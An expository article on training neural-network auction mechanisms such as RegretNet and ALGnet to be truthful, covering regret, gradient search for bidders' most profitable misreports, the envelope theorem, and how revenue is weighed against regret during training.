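# Searching for Profitable Misreports to Train Truthful Market Mechanisms

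## What makes a market mechanism truthful, and why is truthfulness hard to learn?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for markets whose participants hold private information. An auctioneer does not know what the items are worth to the bidders, so she has to rely on their reports, and they will report whatever benefits them most. Game theory predicts how people will behave under given rules. *Differentiable Economics*, an overview in Communications of the ACM, describes mechanism design as the inverse, because it starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that produce it. Since 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to act as the rules. Ordinary training does not stop participants from profiting by lying to such a network, so researchers usually add a search for each participant's most profitable lie and penalize the network for the gain.

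### Reports, outcomes and truthfulness

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome. In an auction, the outcome is an allocation (who gets what), which may involve chance, and payments (who pays what). A bidder's utility is the value she receives minus what she pays. Suppose a lamp is worth 0.6 to her and a chair 0.3. If she gets the lamp for certain and the chair with probability one half, and pays 0.5, her utility is 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.25. This sum assumes that values add up across items, as in most of the research, where each value is usually drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The valuation profile is the list of all bidders' true values for all items, and a misreport is any report that differs from the bidder's true values.

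Suppose two bidders compete for a single item. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other bidder's report. A bidder's own report affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. If the item is worth 0.8 to her and her rival reports 0.5, reporting truthfully wins her the item for less than it is worth to her. If her rival reports 0.9, she would have to overpay to win, and reporting truthfully means she loses. The second-price auction is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), which means that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A first-price auction is not truthful, because the winner pays her own report. A winner who reports truthfully pays exactly what the item is worth to her, so she would have done better with a lower report that still won.

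Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) is weaker than DSIC, requiring only that no participant gain on average by misreporting when the others report truthfully. For example, suppose the winner of a first-price auction pays half of her own report. A bidder with value v who reports b against a truthful rival, whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, wins with probability b. Her expected utility is b(v − b/2), which is largest at b = v, so honesty is her best policy on average. She can still gain by misreporting in particular cases. With a value of 0.8 against a rival's 0.5, she pays 0.4 if she reports truthfully but would pay only about 0.25 if she reported just above 0.5. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, note that under DSIC bidders don't need to know how their rivals' values are distributed. That robustness may reduce the seller's revenue, because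 with several items the best DSIC auction can earn strictly less than the best BIC one.

Designers also want individual rationality (IR), which means that a participant who reports truthfully never ends up worse off than by staying out. A second-price auction that charges everyone an entry fee of 0.1 is still truthful, since no report changes the fee, but it violates IR because the loser pays 0.1 and gets nothing. A first-price auction satisfies IR because a truthful bidder never loses money, but it isn't truthful because she has an incentive to misreport.

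### Regret

Regret puts a number on the temptation to lie. For bidder i on valuation profile v it is

regret_i(v) = max over b of u_i(v_i; (b, v_-i)) − u_i(v_i; (v_i, v_-i)).

Here u_i(v_i; (b, v_-i)) is the utility of a bidder whose true values are v_i when she reports b and the others report v_-i. The first term is the highest utility she could get from any report, and the second is her utility from reporting truthfully. Since b may equal v_i, regret is never negative. It is called ex post regret because the calculation treats the others' reports as already fixed.

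In the first-price auction, the bidder with value 0.8 who faces a bid of 0.5 gets utility 0 from bidding truthfully and almost 0.3 from bidding just above 0.5. Her regret is 0.3, the limit of her gain as her bid approaches 0.5 from above. More generally, a bidder with value x facing a truthful rival with value y has regret x − y when x > y and 0 otherwise. Expected regret is the average over valuation profiles. For two independent values uniform on [0, 1], integrating x − y over y from 0 to x gives x²/2, and integrating that over x from 0 to 1 gives 1/6 for each bidder. In the second-price auction, regret is 0 on every profile.

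The half-price rule is BIC but has an expected regret of 1/8. When the bidder has the higher value, she could have saved half the difference by bidding lower, which contributes 1/12. When her value lies between y/2 and y, she loses by bidding truthfully but could have won at a profit by overstating her value, which contributes another 1/24. BIC requires only that no misreport be profitable on average over the rival's values, whereas expected regret is computed by finding the best misreport for each value profile and then averaging. A bidder could therefore exploit the half-price rule if she knew her rival's value, but not if she knew only its distribution.

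Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, based their training method on the link between regret and truthfulness. If every valuation profile can occur under the assumed distribution, an auction is DSIC exactly when every bidder's expected regret is zero. This holds even though the regret formula lets only one bidder lie at a time, while DSIC requires truthfulness to be optimal whatever the others report. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, explain that any lie another bidder might tell is also the honest report of some possible bidder, so the average already covers it.

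### Why designers want truthful reports

In a first-price auction, a bidder's best bid depends on what they expect their rival to bid, and the rival faces the same problem. Curry and colleagues point out that even predicting the resulting equilibrium can be difficult, let alone designing an auction whose equilibria are good. Under a truthful mechanism, the designer knows that participants will report their true values and can calculate revenue directly.

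Participants also benefit, because they don't need a strategy and nobody gains an advantage by being good at it. Curry and colleagues give the example of school choice in Boston, where some parents gamed the assignment system by misreporting which schools they preferred, while others did not. Boston replaced the system with a truthful one for reasons of fairness.

Requiring truthfulness also restricts the designer less than one might expect. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, each bids half her value in equilibrium. The half-price rule halves the reports itself, so honest reports lead to the same outcome. The revelation principle generalises this to any equilibrium of any mechanism, since some other mechanism produces the same outcome with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. If the original equilibrium is Bayesian, however, the new mechanism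 is only guaranteed to be BIC, so a designer who wants DSIC may not be able to achieve the same outcome.

### Revenue beyond a single item

It is hard to maximise revenue with a mechanism that is both truthful and individually rational. Truthfulness is easy to achieve if revenue doesn't matter. For example, giving the item to a random bidder for free is truthful and individually rational, but earns nothing.

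In 1981, Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item when bidders have independent values. His auction converts each report v into a virtual value, which in the standard case is v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that a value is at most v and f is the density. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all of them are negative. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the formula gives 2v − 1, so the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5. With two bidders, it earns an average of 5/12, about 0.417, compared with 1/3 without the reserve. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) note in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* that when values are correlated, even approximating the optimal allocation is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is likely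 to exist.

Running Myerson's auction once per item is generally not optimal. With one buyer and two items, pricing each item at 0.5 earns 0.5 in total. Selling only the pair, at about 0.816, earns 0.544, because the sum of two values is easier to predict than either value alone. The optimal mechanism earns 0.549 by offering each item at its own price and the pair at a discount. Mikami (2026), in *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values*, traces the difficulty to two sources. With several items, the terms for one item can depend on the buyer's values for the others, so there is a vast range of possible offers, including lotteries. With several buyers, selling an item to one also means forgoing what another would have paid.

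The general problem for two bidders and two items is still open in late 2026, but Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, gave the first closed-form optimum for several bidders and several items with values drawn independently from one continuous distribution. Their result covers values distributed uniformly between c and c + 1 for any c of at least 91/15 (roughly 6.07). The auction splits the items when each bidder beats the other on a different item by more than 1/3. Otherwise the bidder with the higher total gets both, unless neither total clears a reserve slightly above 2c, in which case the seller keeps both.

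They also solved the problem for every c ≥ 0 when the seller must sell both items. At c = 0 this requirement lowers revenue, since the best such auction earns 637/810, about 0.786, while two separate Myerson auctions that may withhold items earn 0.833. The standard case, with values from 0 to 1 and a seller free to withhold, "remains unresolved", but the optimal revenue is known to lie in a fairly narrow range. The best known truthful auction earns about 0.876, and Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, computed a certified upper bound of 0.892.

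A general formula seems a long way off. Liu and colleagues found an explicit optimal auction for any number of bidders and items when every value is one of two numbers. They also proved that once the number of possible values can grow, computing the exact optimum is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a large combinatorial puzzle), even with a single buyer or only two items.

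### Linear programming and its cost

An optimal auction can still be computed when no formula for it is known. *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traces the computational approach to Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, who wrote mechanism design as a linear program in the early 2000s. The method restricts each value to a few levels, lists every possible valuation profile, and gives each profile its own variables for the allocation probabilities and payments. Revenue is linear in those variables, and so is each constraint that a bidder does not gain by misreporting. A standard solver can therefore find the revenue-maximizing truthful auction on this grid of values.

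The table quickly becomes too large to compute. With n bidders, m items and D levels per value, there are D^(nm) profiles, each with n payments and nm probabilities. For 2 bidders, 3 items and 5 levels, that makes 15,625 profiles and 125,000 variables. Each bidder could report any of 125 combinations of values, so there are about 3.9 million truthfulness and participation conditions. Dütting and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve this program and could not finish any finer grid within a week. With 7 levels, there would be about 940,000 variables and 81 million conditions. Seven years later, Jiang and colleagues could solve the program for 2 bidders and 2 items with up to 10 levels per value, but found it intractable at 12.

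The answer also does not carry over cleanly to continuous values. Dütting and colleagues applied their 5-level solution by rounding each report to the nearest grid point. The resulting auction had an average regret of 0.019 and charged some truthful bidders more than their items were worth to them, which also inflated its revenue. Jiang and colleagues round every value up to a grid point, and with 10 levels the program's optimal revenue is 1.021, well above what any truthful auction can earn in the continuous problem.

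### Why a network does not learn truthfulness by itself

A neural network needs no table. It takes reports of any values as input and outputs allocation probabilities and payments, and its number of parameters need not grow with the number of profiles. Dütting and colleagues trained one for the same 2 bidders and 3 items in about nine hours. Unlike the linear program, though, the network has no explicit list of lies to rule out.

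Training for revenue alone draws valuation profiles from the assumed distribution, treats them as honest reports, and adjusts the network to raise payments. If the network's design secures IR by capping each payment at the reported value of what the bidder receives, then with one item and two uniform bidders, the best-scoring network is the first-price auction. On honest reports it collects the higher of the two values, which averages 2/3 and is 60% more than Myerson's optimum. The seller would not actually earn this revenue, because bidders would bid below their values. In the equilibrium where each bids half her value, the seller gets 1/3 on average, less than Myerson's auction would earn. Higher payments still improve the training score because the misreports they would provoke never appear in the training data.

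More data of the same kind would not help. Truthfulness constrains how the network's output on one profile relates to its outputs on every other profile that a single bidder could create by changing her report. With ten items, each bidder's alternative reports on each profile fill a ten-dimensional cube. For a single item, theory reduces truthfulness to a manageable condition. A higher report must never lower the chance of winning, and the payments then follow from the allocation. With several bidders and several items, truthfulness is much harder to impose, though some designs guarantee it by construction. For an unrestricted network, the maximum in the regret formula generally has no closed form, so even measuring one bidder's regret on one profile requires solving an optimisation problem over all her possible reports.

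## How does searching for the best lie train the mechanism?

Because no formula gives a bidder's best misreport, the training procedure has to search for it. Dütting and colleagues made that search part of every training step of RegretNet, the auction network they first posted in June 2017. For each valuation profile and each bidder, the procedure looks for a report that would have served her better than the truth. It then adjusts the network to reduce this lie's advantage over the truth, and searches again. The training data contain only true valuations and all the lies come from the search, so the designer does not have to predict how real bidders would try to manipulate the auction.

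### The network

RegretNet feeds the full table of reports into two ordinary feed-forward networks, one for the allocation and one for the payments. The allocation network computes a score s_ij for each bidder i and item j, plus a score for a dummy bidder who stands for the seller keeping the item. A function called softmax then converts the scores for each item into probabilities:

z_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_kj) over all bidders k and the dummy).

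If the scores for a lamp are 2 for the first bidder, 1 for the second and 0 for the dummy, the first bidder gets it with probability 0.67, the second gets it with probability 0.24, and the seller keeps it with probability 0.09. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so the network can never allocate the same item twice.

The payment network outputs a fraction f_i between 0 and 1 for each bidder and charges her that fraction of the reported value of what she gets:

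p_i = f_i × (sum over items j of z_ij × b_ij).

Suppose the first bidder reports 0.6 for the lamp and 0.3 for a chair, which she gets with probability one half. Her allocation has a reported value of 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and she pays a fraction 0.8 of that, or 0.44. If her report was truthful, she keeps the other 0.11. Since the fraction never exceeds 1, the auction is individually rational for any parameters, even before training.

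The payment rule also gives bidders an incentive to lie. A bidder pays a fraction of the value she reports, so reporting less benefits her unless her chances of winning fall enough, or the fraction rises enough, to cancel the saving. The architecture does not guarantee that these changes will cancel it.

Dütting and colleagues also designed versions for other kinds of bidders. When each bidder wants only one item, the network computes two sets of scores, normalizes one across bidders and the other across items, and uses the smaller of the two results. This keeps the total for each item and the total for each bidder at most 1. When a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its items' values, the network outputs a probability for every possible bundle, which is practical only for a few items.

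The softmax also makes the search possible. RegretNet's probabilities and payments vary smoothly with the reports, so the search can follow the slope of a bidder's utility. In a second-price auction, by contrast, a small change in a bid usually has no effect unless it changes who wins.

### One training step

In the inner loop, the procedure freezes the network and optimizes one bidder's report. It computes her utility from her true values and the outcome her misreport would produce if everyone else reported truthfully. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding how a network's parameters affect its output, can also find how the input affects it. The procedure uses this to move the report a small step in the direction that raises her utility, then repeats. *Auction learning as a two-player game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) describes the inner loop as essentially the bidders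 trying to maximize their utility in the current auction.

In the outer loop, the misreports stay fixed and the network changes. The estimated regret is the bidder's utility at the misreport minus her utility at the truth, averaged over the profiles. The loss consists of negative revenue plus a penalty that grows with this regret. In short:

```
for each minibatch of valuation profiles v:

    # inner loop: the network's parameters w stay fixed
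    fetch a stored misreport b_i for each bidder i on each profile
    repeat 25 times:
        b_i <- b_i + step size × slope of u_i(v_i; (b_i, v_-i)) in b_i

    # outer loop: the misreports b_i stay fixed
    regret_i <- average of (bidder i's utility from reporting b_i, minus her utility from the truth)
    loss     <- -(average revenue on truthful reports) + penalty(regrets)
    w        <- w - learning rate × gradient of loss in w

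    store the misreports for the next pass through the data
```

The update can shrink the gap by making the lie less attractive, through a higher price or a smaller chance of winning, or by making honesty more attractive, for example by charging truthful bidders less. The second option directly reduces revenue, so the outcome depends on the weight of the penalty, which the procedure raises as training goes on.

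Dütting and colleagues also tried a cruder search that drew 100 random misreports per profile and kept the best. With one or two bidders and two items, this worked about as well as following the slope. With ten items it left more regret, because 100 points cover very little of a ten-dimensional space.

### A worked example

This example is much simpler than the auctions RegretNet is meant for, but it uses the same steps. One bidder has a value v for one item, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If she reports b, she gets the item with probability b and pays cb². The only trainable parameter is c. The reported value of what she gets is b × b, so c is the fraction of that value she pays, like RegretNet's payment fraction. The auction is therefore individually rational for any c up to 1.

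Her utility is vb − cb². Its slope in b is v − 2cb, which is zero at

b = v/(2c).

This is her best misreport when c is at least 1/2. It gives her a utility of v²/(4c), while the truth gives her (1 − c)v², so her regret is

v²/(4c) − (1 − c)v² = v²(2c − 1)²/(4c).

The regret is zero for every v if and only if c = 1/2. Training for revenue alone would push c up to 1, because truthful reports bring in c/3 on average.

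Now let v = 0.5 and c = 0.8. Reporting truthfully earns her 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Her best misreport is 0.3125, which earns her 0.078, so her regret is 0.028. Suppose the search starts from the truth with a step size of 0.1. The slope there is 0.5 − 1.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, so the first step lowers her report to 0.47. The slope at 0.47 is −0.252, so the second step lowers it to 0.445. The table shows how the search continues.

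| Ascent steps | Report b | Gain over the truth | Gradient in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.391 | 0.023 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.027 | 0.131 |
| 25 | 0.315 | 0.028 | 0.151 |
| Exact maximum | 0.3125 | 0.028 | 0.152 |

The outer loop uses the last column. With b fixed, the gain from lying is (vb − cb²) − (v² − cv²), and its derivative in c is v² − b². At the best misreport this is 0.25 − 0.098 = 0.152. The gradient is positive, so an update that reduces the regret lowers c. With a learning rate of 0.1, c falls from 0.8 to 0.785 and the regret from 0.0281 to 0.0258. The best misreport moves to 0.319, a little closer to the truth. Further updates bring c towards 1/2, where the best report is the truth and the gradient is zero. If c started below 1/2, the bidder would gain by reporting b above v, so the gradient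 would be negative and the updates would raise c.

Maximizing revenue, by contrast, pushes c up, because a truthful bidder on this profile pays cv², which rises by 0.25 for each unit of c. Training therefore lowers c only if the weight on regret is more than about 1.6.

### Why the misreport can stay fixed

The calculation above treated b as a constant, although the best misreport depends on c. The full derivative of the regret has two terms:

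d(regret)/dc = (slope of the gain in c) + (slope of the gain in b) × (change in the best b per unit of c).

The second term vanishes because the gain peaks at the best misreport, so its slope in b is zero there. This holds even though the best misreport itself changes with c, by −0.39 per unit in the example. If the best misreport lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope may not be zero, but the misreport normally stays at the edge when c changes slightly, so the term still vanishes.

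On a graph of gain against c, each fixed lie b gives a straight line. The regret is the upper edge, or envelope, of all these lines, because for each c the bidder picks the lie with the highest gain. Wherever a single line touches the envelope, the two have the same slope, so the outer loop does not have to calculate how a change in the network would have altered each of the 25 ascent steps.

Economists call this result the envelope theorem. Milgrom and Segal (2002) proved in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that the formula holds for any set of choices wherever the maximum is differentiable, and applied it to mechanism design. In machine learning, the usual reference is Danskin's theorem of 1966. The version in Cevher's *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023) requires a closed and bounded set of choices and an objective whose gradient in the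 parameters is continuous. RegretNet meets both conditions when values lie between 0 and 1, because it uses smooth functions throughout. So if there is exactly one best misreport, the gradient of the regret is the gradient at that misreport.

When several misreports are equally profitable, the gradient at one of them may not show how to reduce the bidder's best gain. Cevher gives the example of choosing δ between −1 and 1 to maximize xδ. The maximum is |x|, and at x = 0 every δ is equally good. Picking δ = 1 gives a slope of 1, which suggests that lowering x would reduce the maximum, but |x| rises in both directions. In an auction, a bidder might gain equally from overstating and from understating her value, and an update that removes one incentive could strengthen the other. Some ties are harmless. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) includes a version of the theorem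 in which the gradient exists as long as every maximizer gives the same one. For instance, if an item has a posted price, every report above the price buys it on the same terms, so it doesn't matter which of them the search finds.

The more serious requirement is that the search must reach a true maximum, which 25 steps of gradient ascent don't guarantee. Stopping early can distort the gradient more than the regret. After five steps in the example, the search has found 83% of the possible gain, but the gradient is only 64% of its correct value, because the gain levels off near its peak while the gradient keeps changing. The gradient can even have the wrong sign. A search that starts at 0.7 and stops after two steps ends at 0.586, an overstatement that loses the bidder money. Holding that report fixed gives a gradient of −0.093, which would push c up, away from the truthful value. *Optimization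 and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) contains the same warning for image classifiers: when the inner solution is far from optimal, the resulting update "can be misleading", and in practice people usually stop the search early.

With several items, the search may also stop at a local maximum and miss a more profitable lie. The update still reduces the profit from the lie that the search found, but the most profitable lie may remain profitable.

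### How far the likeness to adversarial training goes

Adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, works in much the same way. Dütting and colleagues mention the resemblance in a footnote, and Curry and colleagues call the two processes "remarkably similar". The standard version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posted in the same month as RegretNet. It chooses the classifier's parameters θ to solve

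minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the classifier's loss and S a set of small changes to the image. The inner loop freezes the classifier and changes the pixels to raise the loss, and the outer loop then trains the classifier on the altered image. A network trained without this method recognized 99.2% of handwritten digits, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. A network trained against a 40-step search still recognized 89.3% under the strongest attack in the main tests.

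These classifiers also rely on the envelope argument, with weaker justification. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks are not smooth and that their search finds only approximate maxima, but the training loss still fell steadily. They also stated that the gradient at any single maximizer gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample and proposed a method that looks for a direction that does lower the loss. The new method improved robustness faster early in training, but the ordinary method still gave better results on one common type of network, which Latorre and colleagues said current theory could not explain. Cevher comments that the flaw does not seem to matter in practice. That is encouraging for RegretNet, though the evidence comes from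 image classifiers rather than auctions.

One difference is what the two sides want. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) describe the standard way of training classifiers as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the classifier loses, though they think it should not be set up this way. A bidder, by contrast, wants a good deal for herself and has no interest in hurting the seller. Rahme and colleagues therefore describe auction training as a non-zero-sum game.

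Sometimes a lie benefits both the bidder and the seller. In the worked example with c = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the bidder's best report is 0.625, which raises her utility from 0.150 to 0.156 and her payment from 0.100 to 0.156. This lie still adds to the regret penalty, which is meant to make the mechanism truthful, not to protect revenue. The higher payment matters little for the computation, because the loss measures revenue on truthful reports. The misreport affects only the regret penalty, which the inner loop maximizes.

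The search also has to cover a wider range in an auction. An attacker may change an image only slightly, so that its label stays correct, but a bidder may report anything, so the inner loop has to cover all possible values of every item. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found similar losses each time, which suggests that one start is usually enough. But they searched only small neighbourhoods, so one start may not be enough for an auction.

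The most important difference is that a misreport has no correct outcome for the network to learn, whereas a slightly altered picture of a 3 is still a 3, and the classifier can be trained to label it that way. A misreport is also some other bidder's honest report. When a bidder with value 0.5 reports 0.3125, the auction must treat her the same as a bidder whose value really is 0.3125, so making that report less attractive to the first bidder also changes the outcome for the second. A seller who wants truthful reports may therefore have to give up some revenue, however good the search is.

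### Training settings and first results

Dütting and colleagues trained on 640,000 valuation profiles in minibatches of 128, for up to 80 passes through the data. They updated the network up to 400,000 times, each time after 25 ascent steps on every misreport in the minibatch. Networks for the smaller auctions had two hidden layers of 100 nodes. Both loops used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each step, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the misreports and 0.001 for the network.

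The procedure stored each misreport and resumed from it on the next pass, since 25 steps may be too few for a fresh search. In a demonstration on a trained auction, ten random misreports for a bidder with true values 0.1 and 0.8 all took 40 to 50 steps to converge to those values. With storage, a misreport could receive up to 2,000 steps over the whole of training, although the network kept changing.

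The search was much more thorough in testing than in training. On 10,000 new profiles, it started from 1,000 random misreports, took 2,000 steps from each and kept the largest gain. Later researchers often kept the 25 training steps but tested less thoroughly. Curry and colleagues used 1,000 steps in testing, as did *ProportionNet* (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020).

The table gives some of the original results. Revenue means what the auction collects when everyone reports truthfully.

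| Setting | RegretNet's revenue | Comparison | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items, values from 0 to 1 | 0.554 | 0.550 (optimal) | under 0.001 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items, values from 4 to 16 and from 4 to 7 | 9.734 | 9.781 (optimal) | under 0.001 |
| 1 bidder who wants only one of 2 items, values from 0 to 1 | 0.384 | 0.384 (optimal) | under 0.001 |
| 1 bidder, 10 items, values from 0 to 1 | 3.461 | 3.457 (best price for the whole bundle) | under 0.003 |
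| 2 bidders, 2 items, values from 0 to 1 | 0.878 | 0.862 (best truthful baseline) | under 0.001 |

Where theorists knew the optimal auction, the network came close to it in structure as well as revenue. Plots of who gets what for each pair of values nearly match the theoretical ones, although nothing in the training specified prices or bundles. The method also worked in auctions far too complex for theory or linear programming to solve. With three or five bidders and ten items, RegretNet earned more than a separate Myerson auction for each item or a single one for the whole bundle, and training took less than 13 hours.

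With one bidder and two items, the network earned 0.004 more than the optimum, which no truthful auction can do. Dütting and colleagues acknowledge that this was possible only because the network was not quite truthful. They argue that this slight untruthfulness could hardly explain the result for two bidders and two items, where the lead over the best truthful baseline was four times as large. That baseline came from a search over a family of auctions that are truthful by construction, and the true optimum was unknown, so the comparison alone does not show how much of the lead a fully truthful auction could match.

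Rahme and colleagues later reran RegretNet with one bidder and two items. They got an estimated regret of 0.0001 and a revenue of 0.552, which is still slightly more than the optimum.

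## How should revenue be weighed against the gain from lying?

In the worked example, a bidder who reports b wins with probability b and pays cb². Training on the profile shown lowered c towards its truthful value of 1/2 only if the weight on regret exceeded about 1.6. That is a minimum, but it doesn't determine which weight to use. The network overcharges honest bidders if the weight is too low, and gives up revenue that a truthful auction could have collected if it is too high. Researchers have raised the weight on a schedule, built an exchange rate between revenue and regret into the loss, or set an allowed amount of regret and adjusted the weight during training to meet it.

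### Why no fixed weight is enough

The simplest penalty multiplies regret by a constant λ. With values uniform between 0 and 1, truthful reports in the example bring in c/3 on average, and expected regret is (2c − 1)²/(12c) when c is at least 1/2. Training then minimizes

−c/3 + λ(2c − 1)²/(12c),

and for λ above 4/3 the minimum lies at

c = 1/(2√(1 − 1/λ)).

| Weight λ | c | Revenue | Expected regret |
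|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 or less | 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.2357 | 0.0202 |
| 10 | 0.527 | 0.1757 | 0.00046 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.1675 | 0.000004 |
| No finite weight | 0.500 | 0.1667 | 0 |

No finite weight on regret brings c to exactly 1/2, because the slope of regret is zero there. Moving c from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.0033 to revenue but only 0.00007 to regret, and for any finite weight, a small enough departure from truthfulness adds more revenue than weighted regret. Multiplying a large weight by ten cuts the excess revenue to about a tenth and the regret to about a hundredth.

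An auction with a tiny regret can therefore exceed the truthful auction's revenue by much more than that regret. At λ = 10, the difference is 0.009, about 20 times the regret. This weakens the argument by Dütting and colleagues that RegretNet's slight untruthfulness could hardly explain its revenue lead with two bidders and two items. However, the best known truthful auction has since come close to matching RegretNet's revenue in that setting.

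The same difficulty arises throughout bilevel optimization, where one optimization problem contains another. *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (2019) shows that constraints of the same form as zero regret violate a standard regularity condition at every point that satisfies them, so the usual guarantee of a finite multiplier does not apply. There are exceptions, such as when the inner problem is entirely linear, but a search through a neural network is not linear. Algorithms for such problems often let the penalty grow towards infinity, according to *Limiting Stationarity of Regularized Gap-Function Reformulations for Bilevel Optimization with Unbounded Multipliers* (2026).

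### The augmented Lagrangian

Dütting and colleagues raised the weight during training with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimization under constraints. Their loss is

−revenue + (sum over i of λ_i × regret_i) + (ρ/2) × (sum over i of regret_i)².

Each bidder i has her own multiplier λ_i, and ρ sets the strength of the quadratic term. (Their appendix squares each bidder's regret separately, as later papers do.) After every 100 minibatches, the procedure updates the multipliers:

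λ_i ← λ_i + ρ × regret_i.

The quadratic term penalizes large regret heavily, but its effect fades as regret shrinks. The multiplier accumulates past regret, so its effect persists. If only one bidder can still profit by lying, only her multiplier keeps growing.

Regret is never negative, so these multipliers cannot come back down after growing too large, as they can in most applications, where the constrained quantity can be positive or negative. Their growth also slows, because each increase reduces the regret that drives the next one. If ρ stays at 1 in the one-parameter example and c fully adjusts after each update, λ takes about 7,000 updates to reach 10 and nearly 8 million to reach 100. Training for 80 passes through RegretNet's data allows only 4,000 updates.

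A larger ρ speeds this up. Dütting and colleagues started ρ at 1 and raised it every two passes through the data. They explain that starting with a very large value could cause numerical problems, and they cite a theorem that any ρ above a threshold is enough under some conditions. Such theorems normally require the constraint to have a nonzero slope at the solution, and regret doesn't in the example.

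Since the weight on regret never stops rising, the trained auction also depends on when training ends. Early in training, RegretNet has high revenue and high regret, and both fall later. The designer has to choose the starting weights, how fast they grow and when to stop training, but can't predict from these choices how much regret will remain.

### What happens with the wrong schedule

Rahme and colleagues tested how much the schedule matters by taking the schedules that Dütting and colleagues had used for three auctions and trying each one on all three. The schedule for one bidder and two items (1×2) added 50 to ρ every 10,000 steps. The one for three bidders and ten items (3×10) added 1 every 10,000 steps, and the one for five bidders and ten items (5×10) added 0.25 every 100,000 steps. Over 400,000 steps, ρ would grow by 2,000 under the 1×2 schedule and by 1 under the 5×10 schedule.

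The table gives revenue, with average regret per bidder in brackets.

| Auction | 1×2 schedule | 3×10 schedule | 5×10 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 0.552 (0.0001) | 0.573 (0.0012) | 0.332 (0.0179) |
| 3×10 | 4.825 (0.0007) | 5.527 (0.0017) | 5.880 (0.0047) |
| 5×10 | 4.768 (0.0006) | 5.424 (0.0033) | 6.749 (0.0047) |

The largest auction earned about 30% less with the 1×2 schedule than with its own. Its regret was also lower, but truthfulness doesn't require giving up nearly that much revenue, since ten separate Myerson auctions would earn about 6.72 from the same five bidders with no regret. The penalty probably grew so fast that training settled on a poor auction. With the 5×10 schedule, the smallest auction earned less than the 0.5 available from selling each item at a fixed price, and its regret was over a hundred times higher than with its own schedule.

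Some of the other results are hard to rank. In the 3×10 auction, the 5×10 schedule brought in 6% more revenue than the intended one, but with almost three times the regret. The augmented Lagrangian does not give a fixed ranking of the auctions, because the order changes as the multipliers rise. Rahme and colleagues compare an auction with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 to one with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01. With ρ = 1, the first has the lower loss when λ is 0.1, and the second when λ is 10.

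### A loss without a schedule

Rahme and colleagues therefore proposed a loss that stays the same throughout training. For revenue P and total regret R, it is

−(√P − √R) + R.

The square roots come from a theorem that any one-bidder auction can be converted into a truthful one with revenue of at least (√P − √R)². Whether the same holds for several bidders is an open question, so in that case the loss is justified by its results. Rahme and colleagues added the final R because they found that it sped up training. The auction with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 is better as measured by √P − √R, scoring 0.900 against 0.864.

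The square root also removes the problem with fixed weights. In the gradient of the loss, a unit of regret counts √(P/R) + 2√P times as much as a unit of revenue. This ratio is about 33 at a revenue of 0.555 and a regret of 0.00055, and it grows without limit as regret approaches zero. In the one-parameter example, √P − √R simplifies to 1/√(12c) for c ≥ 1/2, which is largest at c = 1/2, so the loss leads to the truthful auction without any schedule.

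ALGnet, the system that Rahme and colleagues trained with this loss, matched RegretNet's published revenue without a separate schedule for each auction. It earned 5.562 in the 3×10 auction, against RegretNet's 5.541, and 6.781 in the 5×10 auction, against 6.778, with regret in the same range. ALGnet also replaces the search for misreports with a second network that predicts them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

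ALGnet did not reach zero regret either. With one bidder and two items, it earned 0.555, above the optimum of 0.550, with a regret of 0.00055. The optimal auction changes abruptly when a bidder's values cross certain thresholds, and a smooth network can only approximate those jumps. For this auction, the reported averages give a √P − √R of 0.722 for ALGnet and 0.733 for the rerun of RegretNet with its own tuned schedule, so RegretNet did better by ALGnet's own standard. In the 5×10 auction, ALGnet scored higher, with 2.465 against 2.445.

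Where Rahme and colleagues describe training as a game, they misprint the loss formula, writing √P + √R instead of √P − √R. Implemented as printed, the loss would reward the network for increasing total regret up to 0.25.

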